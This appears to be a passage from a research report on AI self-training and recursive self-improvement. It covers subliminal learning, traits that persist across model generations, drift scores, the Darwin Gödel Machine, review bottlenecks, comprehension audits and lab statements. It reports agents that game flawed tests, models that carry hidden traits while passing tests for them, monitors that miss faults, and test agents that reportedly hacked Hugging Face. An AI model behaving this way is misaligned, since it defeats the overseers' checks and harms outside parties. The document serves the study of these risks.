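Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of one training method. That is a fair description of the effect in the small open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the conclusion is less certain for those models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A system that trains on its own output also automatically meets the most important condition for subliminal learning, which is that the teacher and student come from the same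 model.

Filtering therefore gives people less control over self-training than it seems to. A reader could still catch the biased filter that Pope and his co-workers described, but nobody could detect a preference for owls by reading a list of numbers. The system might not detect it either, in which case it wouldn't meet the assumption in Everitt and colleagues' theorem that an agent can predict what each edit will do.

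Most defences work only if people already know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that doesn't require that knowledge. The teacher produces several data sets on different subjects, and the developers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each. A hidden trait should change every copy's weights in nearly the same way, while useful skills should change them by different amounts.

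Suppose that across four copies, the change in one direction is 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and in another it is 8, 2, 5 and 1. The second change has a larger average (4 compared with 1) but also a much larger variance (7.5 compared with 0.005). Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the first direction and about 0.5 for the second, so the steady change stands out. Developers can then exaggerate that change and see how the model behaves. In the experiments, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations.

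Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in a model with seven billion weights. The calculation always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. The calculation would also miss a trait that the tasks themselves require, or one that some data sets pass on much more strongly than others.

### Whether an inherited trait fades or grows

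Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a hidden trait through ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Each model produced lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter. That copy then produced the numbers for the next generation.

When asked to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls every time. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. In the rule for errors, b is zero here because nobody adds owl text after the start, and a is below 1. But a moved closer to 1, from an average of 0.86 between the first and fifth generations to 0.93 between the fifth and tenth. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would ever disappear.

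Vo and colleagues also measured how far each network's internal activity had shifted toward that of the first owl-loving models. In the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% of its original size. Without the default instructions, the same models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, yet the shift was present for every question. Adding the tenth generation's own shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without those instructions, so a model can carry the trait and still pass a test for it.

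These figures come from a harmless trait, and the researchers chose two of the three starting models because unusually many of their answers passed the filter. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven traits, including misalignment and sycophancy, using training text that showed them openly. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples to give it a trait, had it answer everyday questions, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the process.

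The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In a version of the experiment that used documents instead of conversations, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Small changes to the setup affected whether a trait grew. A superstitious optimism called "lucky" grew when the experiment started with 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth round when it started with 26. Misalignment grew in Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per round, but not with 50. Models whose traits grew also became less coherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, which a developer would easily notice.

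Traits grew much more reliably when each round continued from the weights of the last one. These runs used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, with favoured answers from the latest model and rejected ones from the original. "Lucky" and a gushing mysticism called "bliss" rose from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, and most of the "lucky" models remained fairly coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

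Unsurprisingly, a trait grows when every round rewards the model for moving away from where it began. Roe and colleagues designed this setup to represent users who always prefer the newest version, and real users may not. But a self-modifying system normally keeps its changes, so it resembles this experiment more than the ones that restart each time. Developers could reduce the risk by training each new version from a known copy, though they would have to repeat useful training.

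### Drift in SAHOO

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift while a system improves its own work. Qwen3-8B answered a question in programming, mathematics or general knowledge, then revised its answer for up to 20 rounds using feedback on the previous attempt. After each round, a program calculated how much the output had changed since the start:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

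Each measure normally runs from 0 to 1. "Distribution" compares recent answers as a group with the earlier ones, and "structure" covers features such as length and lists. The researchers chose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using practice tasks where people had judged whether the answers had drifted.

If the email assistant rewrote a reply and scored 0.2 for meaning, 0.3 for distribution, 0.8 for structure and 0.5 for vocabulary, its drift would be 0.39. That is close to the threshold, but the largest contribution comes from the new layout. A reply that changed "we can't refund you" to "we can refund you" would probably score much lower, although the company would care far more about that change.

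Across 189 tasks, the average quality score rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 on questions that test truthfulness. Drift rose at first and levelled off within three to five rounds, with averages between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke no rules in programming or mathematics, but it broke rules 170 times on the truthfulness questions, and 91 of these violations were fabrications.

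The levelling off is consistent with a being below 1. Sahoo and colleagues derive essentially the same rule for drift, but they don't estimate a from their results. The process also stopped whenever drift passed the threshold, which partly explains the low averages. The researchers ran no comparison without the safeguards, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevented anything. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

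The main limitation for questions about successive generations is that the system revised its answers through new prompts, and the paper describes no retraining of the weights. The measure also uses the first version as its standard, so if that version was already misaligned, a low score would mean only that the system had stayed misaligned.

### Whether misalignment compounds

Anthropic warned in 2026 that misalignment could compound from one generation of models to the next. Sahoo and colleagues describe a gradual form, in which no single round breaks a rule but the system ends up far from its objectives. Misalignment compounds in the strict sense only if a is above 1 for the system's goals.

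Model collapse is evidence about data quality. Xie and Hu distinguish it from subliminal learning because collapse always worsens a model's performance, while an inherited trait may be harmless or harmful and need not affect performance. SAHOO's drift score measures changes in answers, whatever their cause. The experiments by Vo's and Roe's groups come closer to measuring goals because they track a disposition from one model to the next, though a model that mentions owls isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. Absolute Zero's models chose their own tasks, unlike the models in those experiments, but their 200-step decline took place within a single run.

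Vo's and Roe's groups also planted a trait at the start and tracked it, which helps estimate a, the share of accumulated loss that the next model inherits, but gives very little information about b, the new loss added each round. A system that keeps training itself could add new faults every round. Suppose each round added a loss of 5 percentage points in safe answers, roughly the drop on HarmBench from Absolute Zero's training. If the next model inherited 90% of the accumulated loss, the loss would level off at 50 points, even though each old fault was fading. If people also removed a third of the inherited loss each round, a would fall to 0.6 and the loss would level off at 12.5 points.

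## Whether people can test, understand and undo each change in time

In each round, people can remove inherited faults only if they find them before the next round begins. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be too slow to correct machines that learn.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) discussed programs that had learned to play checkers. Such a program stopped playing from time to time to review its past games. It looked for the weights, on factors such as captured pieces and freedom to move, that best matched the games it had won, and then played with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

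Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it too late, like a driver who hits a wall before he has time to brake. Being able to switch a machine off isn't enough if nobody knows it needs switching off. He gave the example of a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum output. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

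Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer known for his checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In an extract on the website Today in Science History, he writes that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from malfunctions, only what someone put into it comes out. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel later praised Wiener's earlier paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, as level-headed, unlike some of the papers that came after it.

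Samuel's reply addresses where a machine's goals come from, but not how quickly people can react. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner specified. When a system modifies itself, its behavior can also "follow from" its instructions much more loosely. The email assistant's rule "Treat silence as approval" follows from an instruction to learn from feedback, but the developers never intended the rule and might not know it exists. People may also not discover what their systems have done until later. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended.

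### How the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes

One way to keep up is to have a program check every change. Instead of the original Gödel machine's proof, *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses an acceptance test, a check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes part of the system. The process starts with a single coding agent, built around a language model whose weights stay fixed, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round works as follows:

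1. An outer program picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have produced few successors, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
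5. The outer program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The main experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first. In a separate run on Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

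The archive contributed to these gains. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents, and a system that discarded such agents would have lost that line. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each change built on the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder.

The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and little access to the internet, and allowed them to change only their own Python code. They also monitored the changes and kept a full record of which agent had produced which, so they could go back to any earlier version. They found no harmful behaviour. The experiment produced 80 new agents in two weeks, or about six a day, few enough for a small team to examine individually.

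### Why a fixed test becomes a weaker guide

The test is the weaker part of this arrangement. Some versions in the project passed a check without doing the task it was supposed to measure.

A high score can also be partly luck. Suppose 80 agents all have the same true success rate of 40%, and each attempts 60 tasks. The best of them will typically score about 55% by chance alone. If that agent then attempts 140 new tasks and solves 40%, its combined score is still between 44% and 45%, because the lucky results count towards the total. Only a score based entirely on new tasks would be free of this bias.

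The Darwin Gödel Machine's results were not due to luck, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot tasks. It kept its advantage when the researchers replaced its language model.

Flaws in a test are harder to deal with, because adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't remove them. Suppose one proposed change in 20 raises the score by making the agent better, and one in 1,000 raises it by exploiting a flaw in the test. About 2% of the changes that raise the score are then exploits. Now suppose the agent has made the easy improvements, and only one proposed change in 2,000 makes it better. If exploits are as common as before, two-thirds of the changes that raise the score are now exploits.

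The test gives worse guidance by the end, even though nobody has changed it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Exploits could also become more common, because agents that read their own test logs can learn how the test works, and more skilled agents might learn more from those logs.

People can reduce the problem by hiding some tests, replacing them regularly, and comparing the score used for selection with one that wasn't, as Chen and colleagues did with their automated researchers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers acknowledge that a system which improves against an incomplete test could become more misaligned over generations. They suggest exploring a component that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system, but that the system can't modify.

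Later systems include the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, considers an agent's whole line of descendants when it decides which agents to develop. This may identify promising agents that an immediate test would undervalue, but it doesn't help a person who must decide today whether a change is safe, because the descendants don't exist yet. Another, Gödel Agent, can alter its program while running, so there may be no natural pause in which to test a change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with Hyperagents as systems that can also change their procedure for making modifications.

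### Limits that regulators set in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union already allow products to keep learning after approval, but they ask the maker to describe the changes beforehand.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use.

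Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan lets the maker retrain it for new models of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 94% of bleeds and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy patients on a reserved set of scans. A retrained version that finds 95% of bleeds but clears only 88% of healthy patients fails, so the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to look for tumours as well.

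The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the law's requirements, and generally must do so again after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, which could happen if a recruitment program learned from its own shortlists.

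Both sets of rules bring self-modification closer to curated training. People choose the permitted changes and the test before learning begins, so they can predict the range of possible results, though not the exact result. This works for a scanner program with one job but doesn't suit the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose purpose is to invent features that nobody has listed.

The tests in such plans can also become less reliable as more versions are tried against the same reserved scans. This matters little when a maker retrains its program twice a year. But a program that updated itself every night and kept whatever passed would try 365 versions a year, so the maker would need to keep supplying new scans.

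These rules also have gaps for AI development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that rules triggered by public release don't cover a model that a laboratory uses internally to build its next one. They also note that the AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to understand the systems' abilities and limits, but doesn't clearly specify how well. US banking regulators have long checked mathematical models, but their 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

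### A system that makes 210 changes a day

Even a good review process fails if there is too much to review. Suppose an AI system proposes 210 changes a day to its own code, and its developers can properly review 100. If no change takes effect before review, people keep control, but the system improves at less than half the speed it could. The queue grows by 110 a day. After 30 days it contains 3,300 changes, and a new one waits 33 days for review.

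The developers might instead let every change take effect immediately and review them in order afterwards. By the end of day 30, they would have read 3,000 changes and reached those from day 15. The system would have made 3,300 more since the last one they read, and any of these might depend on it. If that change was harmful, they could delete it and risk breaking later ones, or restore the copy from day 14 and lose about half a month's work.

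Reviewers could also read only some of the changes. Suppose one change in 200 is harmful, or about 32 in 30 days, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the harmful changes they read. A reviewer with less than half as much time for each change might catch only 40%.

| How the developers review | Harmful changes that get through in 30 days |
|---|---|
| They read all 210 carefully, with twice the staff | About 6 |
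| They read 100 at random | About 20 |
| They read all 210 in less than half the time each | About 19 |
| A program flags suspicious changes; they read those first, then others at random | About 11 |

The last row assumes a program as accurate as SEABench's monitor, which caught about 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged about 10% of safe ones. Such a program would flag about 21 changes a day, leaving reviewers time for 79 others. Sorting the changes therefore makes up for much of the shortage of reviewers. But if the program always misses a certain kind of fault, people will find it only through the random reviews, and a system that keeps changes that pass could accumulate such faults.

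### What happened to human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with several hundred engineers that ran short of reviewers. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

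Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per human reviewer. The company met the extra demand mostly with automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
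|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These figures are shares of a growing total. If the total tripled over the same period, people commented on more pull requests, but the number nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

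The changes didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. This is some evidence that automated review was good enough for this work. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. A change could also weaken security without causing a fault that developers would notice within two weeks.

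The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools. Its engineers still decided what to build, and they were building customer-support software, not AI. The study is therefore good evidence about how reviewers cope with more code, but provides little evidence about what a self-modifying system would put into that code.

Bodkin and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. People still formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use and 46% for other code.

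People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submitted at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter, a much smaller share than for other accounts. Among projects active throughout the study, the figure was 40%, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues classified these accounts by volume, whether or not they used AI, and people reviewed them less even before coding agents were common. The gap in review between AI and other code also disappears when every contributor counts equally. Reviewers therefore seem to struggle with volume, whether or not they treat AI code differently.

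Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would expect the reverse if reviewers concentrated on the people least familiar with the code.

### Approving a change without understanding it

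A person can approve a change without knowing what it does. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding faults in code. If the same happens in AI laboratories, people could become worse at reviewing AI-written code while the amount of it grows.

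Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to detect this. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people must explain its design, process and results without help from AI. If they can't, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

The auditors don't need to examine everything. If people fail to understand a share f of the work, the chance that n random audits reveal at least one failure is:

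1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. With f at 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Sampling reliably detects a widespread loss of understanding but not a rare and dangerous change. The system in the earlier example would make 18,900 changes in 90 days. If only one were harmful, 17 random audits would have less than a 0.1% chance of selecting it.

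The audits also don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can do that reliably. The people behind an edit like Qwen3.5's could pass by explaining which setting the model had changed and how they had tested the result, even though they couldn't say what else the edit might do. No laboratory has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken them.

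### The laboratories' figures and positions

Anthropic publishes more than most companies about how much of its own work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, it reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure does not measure who decided what to write, how important the code was, or whether a person read it.

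Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. On the scale Anthropic used, from the research group Epoch AI, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The definition therefore requires a person to approve the work Claude leads but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, not to understand it.

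Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the research tasks. They show that AI does much more of the work than it did a year earlier, but they don't measure how well people can control it. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI was advancing much faster, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He said recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei uses the term more broadly than *When AI builds itself* does, applying it to a process in which people still take part. He wants the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

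In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki described this as a system that could complete larger research projects on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards this and hopes the system will advance alignment as well as deep learning. It adds that OpenAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AI to do more of their research, so both would need a way to check research that people didn't do.

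Research that AI speeds up doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the process as a set of feedback loops. A loop's strength depends on the product of its elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 6%, and a 10% rise in research output improves AI by 8%, the product is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. An initial 10% improvement then leads to a further 4.8%, then about 2.3%, and so on, for a total of about 19%.

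If the product were above 1, each improvement would lead to a larger one, just as errors grow from round to round when a is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by themselves but are getting stronger. They distinguish narrow from broad ability because AI could get better at research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. Their estimate relies on limited public data, and they list measurements that AI companies could share to improve it.

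In May 2026, the outside research organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. One problem was that METR learned little about the overall risk from a staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

In November, METR reviewed a later version of the argument after Anthropic gave it access to a large amount of private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated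 progress". The company meets it when its AI's abilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

Other people can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed which important evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

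Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to test each model before it helps build the next one. Suppose thorough testing takes six weeks, the first model takes 24 weeks to build its successor, and each later model takes a fifth less time than the one before. The eighth model would build its successor in about five weeks, before people had finished testing the eighth model itself.

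Developers could prevent this by holding back every model until its tests are complete. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Eli Lifland and others for a compulsory delay before a laboratory can use a new model for AI research. With a six-week delay, the eighth round would take 11 weeks instead of five. A company that expected its rivals to skip the delay would have a strong reason to skip it too.
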